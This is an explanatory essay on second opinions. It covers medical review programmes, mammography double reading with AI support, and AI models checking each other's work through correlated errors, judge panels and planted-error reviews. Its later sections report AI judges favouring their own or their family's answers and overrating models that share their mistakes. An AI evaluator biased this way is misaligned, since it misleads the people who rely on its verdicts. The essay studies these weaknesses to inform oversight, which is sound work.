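Doctors can also be careless, and a diagnosis takes effort that the patient cannot observe. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, examined whether competing opinions give experts a reason to make that effort. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), in *Reveal it or conceal it*, explain that the mechanism relies on there being so many possible problems that two experts who merely guess will never name the same one, so a customer who holds out for two matching recommendations rewards only experts who have looked properly. However, Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find a tension between this incentive and price competition, and they conclude that limiting price competition would make the market work better. Experts are rewarded for careful work only through the profit on the sale, which competition reduces. The matching rule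 also depends on guesses being unrelated. If careless doctors all fall back on the most common diagnosis, two of them will agree without having examined anything, and the same can happen when one AI model reviews another.

### The American surgical programmes

According to *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, the first national programme began in New York in 1972 as a joint venture of Cornell and a benefit fund. Two years later its founder, Eugene McCarthy, reported that second doctors had not confirmed the need for 18.7% of the operations, and that the programme saved $2.63 for every dollar it cost. Congress was looking for ways to contain the costs of Medicare, the public insurance for older people, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Massachusetts and Michigan made second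 opinions mandatory for Medicaid patients in 1976, and Medicare introduced a voluntary programme in 1978.

The research firm Abt Associates evaluated the voluntary version for the government in 1981 and 1982, alongside the mandatory programme in Massachusetts, and concluded that only mandatory programmes could save money because so few patients used the voluntary ones. More recent voluntary schemes have also attracted few patients. *Analysis of second opinion programs*, a survey of German health insurers, found a median of 31 participants per programme, and the insurers had evaluated only 12 of 44 programmes. Surveys cited in *Orthopedic surgeons' and neurologists' attitudes towards second opinions*, an Israeli study, found that 16% to 42% of patients seek second opinions on their own. But some of them do so because they are unhappy with their doctor, which does not necessarily mean that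 the doctor's advice was bad.

In Massachusetts, Abt found that the mandate reduced the volume of surgery by 20%, saving an estimated $1 million a year. The HHS Office of Inspector General attributes the success of mandatory programmes to what it calls the sentinel effect, meaning that surgeons recommend fewer operations when they know another doctor will review each one. The figures are at least consistent with this, because refusals alone are unlikely to explain a 20% fall. Even New York's refusal rate was only 18.7%, and patients may ignore a refusal. In Michigan, where the patient had the final say, half of the patients whom the second doctor advised against surgery had it anyway. If both rates applied, refusals would prevent about 9% of operations, and the rest of the fall would have to come from deterrence or from something else that changed in the same years.

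In 1983 the Inspector General recommended mandatory second-opinion programmes for both Medicare and Medicaid, with estimated savings of $157 million a year. The agency running both schemes refused at first. In 1986 it proposed a rule covering ten common operations in every state's Medicaid programme, but by 1990 it had tentatively decided to drop the rule. The Inspector General agreed after reviewing the evidence again. Fourteen states had mandatory programmes in 1990, but only three evaluated theirs that year, with mixed results. Colorado found lower rates of surgery where patients needed a second opinion. Wisconsin had found savings in 1981 and a break-even in 1985, and its latest evaluation found that the programme paid for itself on only one of the two operations examined so far.

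Michigan ended its programme in 1990. A separate review there had judged only about 3% of the operations it examined unnecessary, and officials thought surgeons had changed their habits, partly because they had become used to colleagues reviewing their decisions. Private insurers reported that the early savings were no longer possible because second doctors now usually confirmed the operation. A failing programme and a completely successful one could both produce these results. In the worked example, the mandate that reduced overtreatment to 2% caught almost nothing. If a state had abolished all review, a return of unnecessary operations might have shown that the mandate had been working. But most states without a mandate required approval before treatment or admission instead, and Michigan moved its checks into a review of that kind.

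### What a refusal rate can show

The usual measure of these programmes was the nonconfirmation rate, the share of proposed operations that the second doctor advises against. Suppose second doctors advise against 113 of 1,000 proposed operations, a rate of 11.3%. It is tempting to read this as the share of operations that were unnecessary. That would be correct only if the second doctors never made a mistake. Three quite different situations would produce the same rate:

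| | Unnecessary operations proposed | Unnecessary, refused | Necessary, refused | Refusals that a third doctor would reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second doctors are always right | 113 | 113 | 0 | 0% |
| Second doctors refuse half of the unnecessary operations and 7% of the necessary ones | 100 | 50 | 63 | 74% |
| Every operation is necessary, and second doctors refuse 11.3% by mistake | 0 | 0 | 113 | 89% |

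The last column is based on the assumption that third doctors judge in the same way as second doctors, but independently of them. In the middle row, most refusals are mistakes, and half of the unnecessary operations go ahead with two doctors' approval.

Letting patients appeal to a third doctor would help a little in choosing between the rows. If the second and third doctors were always right, no appeal would succeed. If most appeals succeeded, either the refusals would include many cases on which competent surgeons differ, or the third doctors would be too lenient. But the third doctors could also be wrong, and the patients with the best case for surgery would presumably be the most likely to appeal, so the reversal rate among appeals might be a poor guide to the refusals nobody contested.

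*Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review of 12 observational studies, found that agreement between first and second opinions on whether the patient needed surgery ranged from 0% to 83%. Second opinions typically came from surgeons in programmes that patients initiated, but from non-surgeons in insurers' programmes. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from differences in training and outlook, without fraud or error on either side. This also means that an insurer could get more refusals by choosing different reviewers.

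Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed the literature on the surgical programmes and concluded that their value remained an open question. Every study had at least one of three weaknesses. Some lacked an appropriate control group, so a fall in surgery may have reflected a change that was happening anyway. Others defined costs and outcomes too narrowly. A patient who avoids an operation may need years of other treatment, or have the operation later, and fewer operations are a benefit only if patients are no worse off. Others were too small or too short to detect changes in the use of medical services across a general population. Wisconsin's evaluation shows how hard it is to find a suitable control group. It compared the medical costs of patients who chose surgery with those of patients who decided against it, but people who can do without an operation are probably healthier to begin with.

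### A rule for pathologists

Many hospitals apply a similar rule to cancer diagnoses. Before treating a patient who was diagnosed elsewhere from a tissue sample, they have their own pathologists review the slides. *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* (1999) covers this practice at Johns Hopkins from April 1995 to December 1996. The hospital's pathologists reviewed 6,171 cases and, in 86 of them (1.4%), changed the diagnosis in a way that meant a major change in treatment or prognosis. Most of these new diagnoses reclassified the tumour or switched between benign and malignant.

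One change in 72 reviews is a much lower yield than the surgical programmes reported, but each change could spare a patient a major operation for a cancer she did not have, or lead to treatment for a missed one. The yield varied widely by organ, from 9.5% for the membranes that line the body cavities and 5.1% for the female reproductive tract to 0.6% for the lung and zero for the endocrine and cardiovascular systems. A hospital short of money could review only the difficult organs. The study nevertheless recommends reviewing the original slides before any major treatment.

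Unlike the surgical mandates, this rule has to get nearly all of its benefit from correcting errors. A pathologist earns nothing extra by calling a tumour malignant, and one at a distant hospital is unlikely to be thinking of a later review at Johns Hopkins. Corrections appear in the data, so a low rate of changes does mean a small direct benefit per case. The second pathologist also examines the same tissue as the first, and disagreements about a slide are narrower than disagreements about whether to operate. Even so, the second diagnosis could be wrong in some of the 86 cases where it differed and prevailed, and some of the 6,085 confirmed diagnoses could be mistakes that both pathologists made.

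### A laboratory gain and a field failure

Experiments can separate fraud from honest disagreement. In *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) set up a laboratory market in which experts both diagnosed and treated customers, and could overtreat them. Overtreatment fell significantly once customers could pay for a second opinion. Lowering the price of second opinions significantly increased their use but did not reduce overtreatment further. The market became more efficient only when second opinions were cheap, because at the higher price customers spent at least as much on searching as they saved on treatment.

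The first finding fits the theory. The second is harder to reconcile with the worked example, in which a cheaper visit leads patients to check even when fraud is less common, which reduces overtreatment. People may react more to the existence of a check than to its exact price, or some sellers may cheat under any conditions.

In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) tested whether second opinions help customers at real computer-repair shops and found no gain. Seven undercover customers visited 103 shops in Berlin, Bonn, Cologne and Munich, each carrying a refurbished desktop computer worth about €750. The researchers had destroyed both memory modules so that the computer would not start. In 33 shops, the customer said only that he had bought the computer used and that it did not work. In 35 others, he added that another shop had already diagnosed a hardware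 problem, which was vague but true. In the last 35, he said that the other shop had found the computer irreparable, which was an incorrect diagnosis. The analysis excludes two shops that turned out to handle only software.

| What the customer said | Successful repairs | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about another shop | 76% (25 of 33) | €189 |
| Another shop found a hardware problem | 68% (23 of 34) | €212 |
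| Another shop found it irreparable | 79% (27 of 34) | €242 |

The differences in repair rates were not statistically significant. Prices were about 20% higher on average when the customer mentioned another shop, and the increase was significant in the "irreparable" version when analyzed separately.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different things. In the laboratory, customers gained the option of going elsewhere. In the German field study, all the customers already had that option, and the shops presumably knew it. The field study instead varied whether customers said they had already been to another shop. Bindra and colleagues suggest that a shop may take this to mean the customer will accept the next offer. In several theoretical models, including Wolinsky's, customers do accept any recommendation on their second visit. Bindra and colleagues also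 suggest that a customer who repeats a wrong diagnosis sounds inexperienced, so the shop may charge more.

The shops also overcharged very little, so the threat of a second opinion could not have lowered prices much. In the longer version of the paper, Bindra and colleagues estimated a fair repair price of €193.90, based on two memory modules at €78 each and an average diagnosis fee of €37.90. The silent customers paid slightly less than that. The failed repairs seem to have come mainly from lack of skill, since almost anyone in Germany can open a repair shop, and the threat of a second opinion cannot make an unskilled technician competent within a week. In earlier experiments with faults that were easier to diagnose, shops had repaired at least 95% of the computers.

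A second opinion can still help against incompetence if the customer visits two shops and tells neither about the other. Of the eight shops that failed the silent customers, four declared the computer irreparable and four advised trying another shop, so the customer knew that the shop could not help him. If failures are independent, two shops chosen at random would both fail only about 6% of the time. Bindra and colleagues used the data from the silent visits to simulate this strategy, with the customer taking the cheaper offer. It was the most promising of the three strategies they compared, and going to one shop and mentioning a second opinion was the worst. The simulation assumes that shops would not change their behavior in response, which is reasonable if only one customer does this.

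Other evidence suggests that merely mentioning a second opinion has little deterrent effect. In the Swiss dental experiment described earlier, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, found significantly more unnecessary recommendations among dentists with open appointments. In one version, according to Bindra and colleagues, the patient said that he had posted his X-ray on a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. Overtreatment fell slightly, but not significantly. *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, by Sah and Loewenstein, reports four experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available. The bias grew when they knew it would be of low quality and shrank when they knew it would be good. Perhaps advisers feel less responsible for what happens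 to the client when the client can consult someone else. If so, a weak second opinion could be worse than none when the first adviser knows about it and the client never uses it.

### When the first doctor is honestly wrong

Most of the theory assumes that experts know what is wrong. Baumann and Rasch (2024), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, instead allow for honest experts who misdiagnose. They find that when the uncertainty is about recognizing minor problems, better diagnosis may lead to more fraud, while customers seek second opinions as often as before.

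In the worked example, a patient who is told that her problem is major may be about to overpay by 4, whether the doctor is lying or mistaken. Her decision to check therefore depends on how often doctors call minor problems major for any reason. When a visit costs 0.5, that rate settles at about 18%. If doctors honestly mistake 10 in every 100 minor problems for major ones, they can lie about roughly 8 more before patients start to check. If a new test halves the honest mistakes to 5, patients at first become more trusting. Doctors can then exaggerate about 13 minor problems before the checking returns, so all the benefit of the better test goes to dishonest doctors. Baumann and Rasch say only that fraud may offset the improvement, and the results become more complicated when doctors also fail to recognise some major problems.

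A mandate would break this link, because the second visit would no longer depend on how suspicious the patient is. But honest error also makes the second opinion less reliable. In the example, the patient can trust any doctor who says "minor", since doctors never understate a problem. If they sometimes do, a patient with two conflicting opinions does not know which to believe, and choosing the cheaper treatment may leave a serious illness untreated.

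Incompetence is the more obvious concern with AI outputs, so a second opinion on them is worthwhile only if it corrects mistakes. Measuring whether the second expert makes different mistakes from the first requires knowing afterwards who was right.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast-cancer screening comes close to making second opinions mandatory. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists look at each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the process in Germany, where the two radiologists read independently and a consensus conference may settle the case. Screening requires these second opinions on a very large scale, and nearly all of the work goes into images of healthy women.

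A Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, compared the first reader alone with double reading on 257,671 mammograms taken between 2014 and 2018. It counted cancers that a tissue examination confirmed at screening or in the following 24 months. The first reader detected 63.7% of them, and double reading detected 73.9%. The share of healthy women correctly cleared barely changed, from 97.8% to 97.9%.

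A second reader improves detection, but by less than one might expect. If the second reader were as good as the first, missed cancers independently of the first, and could recall a woman without the first reader's agreement, the pair would detect about 87% of cancers. The actual rate is lower partly because the two radiologists tend to miss the same cancers, some of which are barely visible or not there yet. Arbitration presumably also lowers the rate when the reader who was right gives way.

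Because radiologists are scarce, researchers in Sweden tested whether AI could take over some of the second reading. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. The software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score to two.

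*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis, which found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, with no significant rise in false alarms. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If that figure counts only readings, about one examination in nine still had two human readers.

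Finding more cancers is not enough to show that the AI arrangement misses fewer. For that the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final figures:

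| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and presents this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance. The headline of ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* makes an even stronger claim, while the trial supports a more modest one. It was designed to show that AI support is not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That is still a very good result for a health service, which gets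 screening of at least comparable safety for a little over half the reading.

Screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found in the two years after it. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light before the next round. Some would have surfaced later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening, but others might never have harmed the woman, and treating them is overtreatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers real benefit the more likely explanation, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should show whether fewer cancers turn up in the AI group.

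MASAI also does not test an AI as an independent second reader. The radiologist could see the AI's marks, and a single AI score decided whether a second radiologist would read the examination. If the AI gave a cancer a low score and the first radiologist trusted it, no one else would check. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a different Swedish study that is closer to a true second opinion, with double reading by one radiologist and an AI. Among 58,344 examinations, the radiologist and the AI together detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 detected by two radiologists.

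### What the later diagnosis adds

Without the follow-up, double reading would only show where the readers agreed and disagreed, as the surgical programmes did. A biopsy can resolve the cases that at least one reader flagged. But when both readers clear a woman who has cancer, nothing in the record distinguishes her from the healthy women they cleared. The 93 interval cancers in MASAI's double-reading group include false agreements of this kind, which further comparison of the two readers could not have revealed.

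Not every interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screenings, was missed at the previous screening, since some tumours grow from nothing visible within two years. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study, software analysed the screening images and gave its highest risk score to 122 of 305 interval cancers, or 40%. Some of these were probably visible, but both radiologists missed them. Another 7.5% received the lowest score, so the AI would have missed them too. Later diagnoses make it possible to measure how often a second checker misses what the first one missed, which can't be measured from the second opinion alone.

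Surgery has no equivalent. Once a surgeon has removed a gall bladder, nobody can observe how the patient would have fared without the operation. Likewise, a patient who followed advice to avoid surgery and feels unwell two years later might have felt worse after an operation. Random assignment partly solves this problem. MASAI compared the outcomes of two groups of women that differed only in who had read their images, so it did not have to establish whether any particular reading was correct. The surgical programmes could have required second opinions for a random half of patients and followed the health of both halves.

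A provider or regulator could also run this kind of comparison with medical chatbots. A health service could give some patients with a lump under the arm the chatbot's advice alone and others the same advice with a second check, then count the late cancer diagnoses and needless biopsies in each group. The comparison would need a great many patients. MASAI enrolled about 106,000 women and followed them for two years, and its results still did not establish that the AI group had fewer missed cancers. In that time, a chatbot's developer may replace the model several times.

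## One AI model reviewing another's work

Since March 2026, Microsoft has offered two kinds of AI second opinion in Researcher, the Copilot tool that writes reports using the web and a company's own files. In Critique, a GPT model from OpenAI writes the draft and a Claude model from Anthropic reviews it, according to Microsoft's help page. In Council, a GPT model and a Claude model each write a complete report on the same question. A separate judge model then summarises where the two reports agree, where they differ and what only one of them contains, as Microsoft describes in its announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026).

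In Critique, one model revises a report drafted by another. The reviewer checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers the whole question and whether each key claim has a citation, then produces an improved version. The user receives only this version, in which any disagreement between the models has already been settled in the reviewer's favour. In Council, two models write reports without seeing each other's, and the user receives both. She can see where they disagree but has to resolve the disagreements herself, which she may not be able to do.

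The two arrangements probably also miss different errors. Suppose a draft on a drug leaves out a dangerous interaction. In Critique, the reviewer has to notice that something is missing from a fluent text. In Council, the second model starts from the question and may mention the interaction without knowing that the first model left it out. The omission then goes undetected only if both models make it or the summary leaves out the difference.

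Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks with a marking scheme for each. Critique scored 7 points (about 14%) higher than the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. It also outscored Researcher using a single model by 3.3 points for breadth and depth, 3.0 for presentation and 2.6 for factual accuracy. Another model, GPT-5.2, did the marking, so a false claim could go undetected if the writing, reviewing and marking models all treated it as true.

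### How often two checkers miss the same error

False agreement occurs when two checkers accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for its rate:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the error correlation, the degree to which they err on the same claims. The first term is the share of false claims that both would accept if their errors were unrelated. If one checker accepts 10% and the other 5%, that share is 0.5%. The second term adds the overlap that arises because some false claims are more likely than others to be accepted by both.

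| Error correlation | False claims both accept, per 1,000 | Share of the better checker's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 25% |
| 0.69 | 50 | 0% |

The last row shows the maximum for these error rates. The better checker accepts only 5% of false claims, so false agreement cannot exceed 5% and the correlation cannot exceed 0.69. Even a correlation of 0.3 makes false agreement five times as common as it would be by chance.

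A checker that shares blind spots with the model it reviews can accept many more wrong answers, but a user would hardly notice a change in its approval rate. The checker in the opening section's table accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. When 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, it accepted 830, of which 2.4% were wrong. If shared blind spots led it to accept 60% of wrong answers instead, it would accept 870, of which 6.9% would be wrong.

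### Why a different model family helps so little

The obvious remedy is to choose the second model from another family, a group of related models usually from one developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 openly available models from five families, which judged whether claims in five datasets were true. They took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. When the two methods accepted the same number of claims, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims according to their answers and 9.1% according to their probes. The probes did better only because each was more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

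With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of specific models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

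Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both. Replacing one checker with an equally good model from another family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. If the replacement is slightly worse and accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5%, almost the same as for the original pair. Two models from the original family that each accept only 15% would reduce it to 6.8%, even with the correlation still at 0.36.

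These models judged fixed claims and gave one-word answers without reasoning first. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models check their own and each other's written solutions to nine sets of problems. Their measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the solutions a checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the solutions. The checker that cut the error rate from 10% to 2.4% has a gain of 7.6 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions, larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would have written.

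Lu and colleagues are thus more positive about mixing families, but part of their comparison is between a model checking itself and another model checking it, which Gorbett and colleagues did not test. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already do so while working. One such family included phrases like "let me check" in 96% of its solutions. A user who pastes an answer back into the chatbot that wrote it is therefore probably using the least useful reviewer. If she uses a different model instead, its accuracy should matter more than its brand.

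As AI models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain because it may be more likely to make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models from different companies.

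### Asking the question both ways

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, which users who need a checker don't know. Gorbett and colleagues measure part of it without knowing the correct answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask each model about the two claims separately. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both claims share an error.

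Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, and these contradictions show at least six shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look exactly like agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that yes-or-no verdicts alone can never reveal these consistent errors. Radiologists have the same problem when both readers miss a cancer, which is then found only through a later diagnosis.

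On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false. The contradictions were enough to prove 2% to 11% false. The method works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones people would most like to use, because such models can still be consistently wrong.

The woman with the lump could try this with two chatbots. In separate conversations, she would ask each whether it is true that she needs a biopsy now, and whether it is true that she does not. If a chatbot answers yes to both, she knows not to rely on it for this question. If both chatbots consistently answer that she can wait, she has learned only that they agree. The two claims must be exact opposites, since "I need a biopsy now" and "I should see a doctor" could both be true.

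### Nine judges and about two votes

More judges seem to offer a way round the problem, since a majority should outvote any one model's peculiar mistakes. How much they add depends again on the correlation. The number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry the same information, is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. If the errors are unrelated, nine judges count as nine. If they are identical, nine count as one.

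*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, five judges would be equivalent to just under 2 votes, and a hundred to about 2.5.

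| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same, with other sentences | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits? | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two AI answers is better? | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge alone beat the panel in three of the four tasks and roughly tied with it in the fourth. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes. Whether judges came from the same company again made little difference. The correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies, and the most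 closely correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

People disagree on many of the sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. That explains only part of the result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80% of the human readers agreed. Kohli estimates that ten human readers would be worth 4 to 6 votes on the three language tasks. Finding the best judge also requires a set of known answers. Someone without such a set may still be better off with a panel than with a judge picked at random.

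Correct answers can lose a majority vote among models even when some of the models give them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on only 84.3%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Wrong answers could still win the vote because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The panel included models that scored below 60%, and a vote among the best four might have done better, but leaving out the weak models requires first testing them on questions with known answers.

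Average correlation also does not show how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models each get 50 of 100 questions wrong, and each pair shares 25 of those errors, as chance would predict. All three could be wrong together on 25 questions or on none. Chen (2026) measured this directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answers to those problems. That failure rate, 5.2%, is more than twice what the correlations between pairs would suggest.

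Even when some model is right, it is hard to tell which. On a mix of easier tests, Chen's best single model scored 92.3%. Choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have raised the score to 96.7%, but the programs Chen trained to choose a model for each question achieved almost none of that improvement.

### Nine hundred reviews of planted errors

Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. Reviewing a document is different because the reviewer has to find the mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and plant five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash then reviewed the work in ten arrangements, with 90 review sessions for each arrangement.

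In the main comparison, Claude reviewed every piece in a fresh session and found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7%. Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same success rates would both have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses is therefore about 0.31, close to the 0.3 in the table above.

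The 14-point gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the use of a different model. A fairer comparison would be between the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces for which Song had both, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini Flash also came from a different company than the writer, Claude, and it did no better than Claude did when reviewing its own work. Separating a reviewer's skill from the effect of using a different model would require each model to both write and review, but Claude wrote everything in this experiment.

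The reviewers also raised many false alarms. Only 31.5% of Claude's findings and 27.5% of GPT-5.4's matched a planted error. Some of the rest may have been real errors that Claude had made before it planted any. In about 9% of the false alarms from outside models, the reviewer reported a nonexistent defect because it relied on its own training data, most often claiming that a feature or tool did not exist. A user who cannot judge the original work can't easily judge these objections either. If she lets the reviewer make the changes itself, as Critique does, it may replace correct statements with wrong ones.

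The 56.7% is also the experiment's highest result. Claude's three rounds of fresh reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best round. Across all combinations of rounds, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. The program that matched findings to errors could credit a review for naming the right line without identifying the mistake. Still, mixed pairs did better throughout, though even the best result missed more than 40% of the errors.

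The results also depended on the kind of work being reviewed. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, Claude did better than the outside models at reviewing its own code, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. All the outside models did better than Claude on the tutorials.

### Judges that favour their own

AI judges can rate their own work too highly, which can bias their verdicts much as a financial interest can bias a human expert's advice. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than an equally inferior one from another model. This comparison is necessary because a strong model may be right to prefer its own work, and because any judge makes more mistakes on hard questions.

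Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether AI judges favour answers from their own model family. Four families of open models wrote answers to 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared the answers in pairs. Each judge's family was represented by another model, so no judge saw its own answers. Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst, which largely explains why the Qwen judge at first seemed strongly biased towards its family and the Yi judge not at all. To separate bias from quality, Awuni and colleagues then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

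A likely reason is that a model can predict text from its own family more easily. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated effect shrank by 61%. The order of the answers was an even larger source of error. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges changed the winner in 55% of cases.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections, so that writing style could not reveal the author. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Hiding the author's name therefore removes one cause of the bias. Written reports still have a familiar style, so a judge from a third model family is safer, and it should see the reports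 in both orders.

Self-preference also complicates Microsoft's test results. GPT-5.2 marked reports that a GPT model had drafted, and the rival system ran on Claude. A preference for familiar text could have widened the gap between their scores, although the marking schemes leave less room for it than an open comparison does. In Council, a judge model summarises two reports written by models from competing companies. Microsoft has not named the judge in the announcement. If it belongs to the same model family as one of the writers, it could give that report's findings more weight.

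A developer that chooses the judge for its own benchmark can benefit from this bias without telling anyone to cheat. Kim and colleagues found a related bias in judges that use their own answers to grade other models. Such a judge overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it counts shared mistakes as correct. It also underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answers are mistaken.

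### When to ask a second model, and when to ask a person

A second model is most useful when it is at least as accurate as the first and checking is easier than doing the work. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic puzzles, and smaller gains for factual knowledge, which covers much of what people ask about medicine and law. A model can check a completed Sudoku just by going through the rows, columns and boxes, but it has to know the law to check which article applies. If the first model learned something false from widely copied text, the second may well have learned it too.

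When two models make the same mistakes, their agreement mostly adds confidence rather than accuracy. Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed experiments in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least four in five of its answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Newer models know more science, but repetition will not correct a mistake that a model makes every time. Agreement between models can also hide a shared disagreement with experts. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' errors in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models' agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts.

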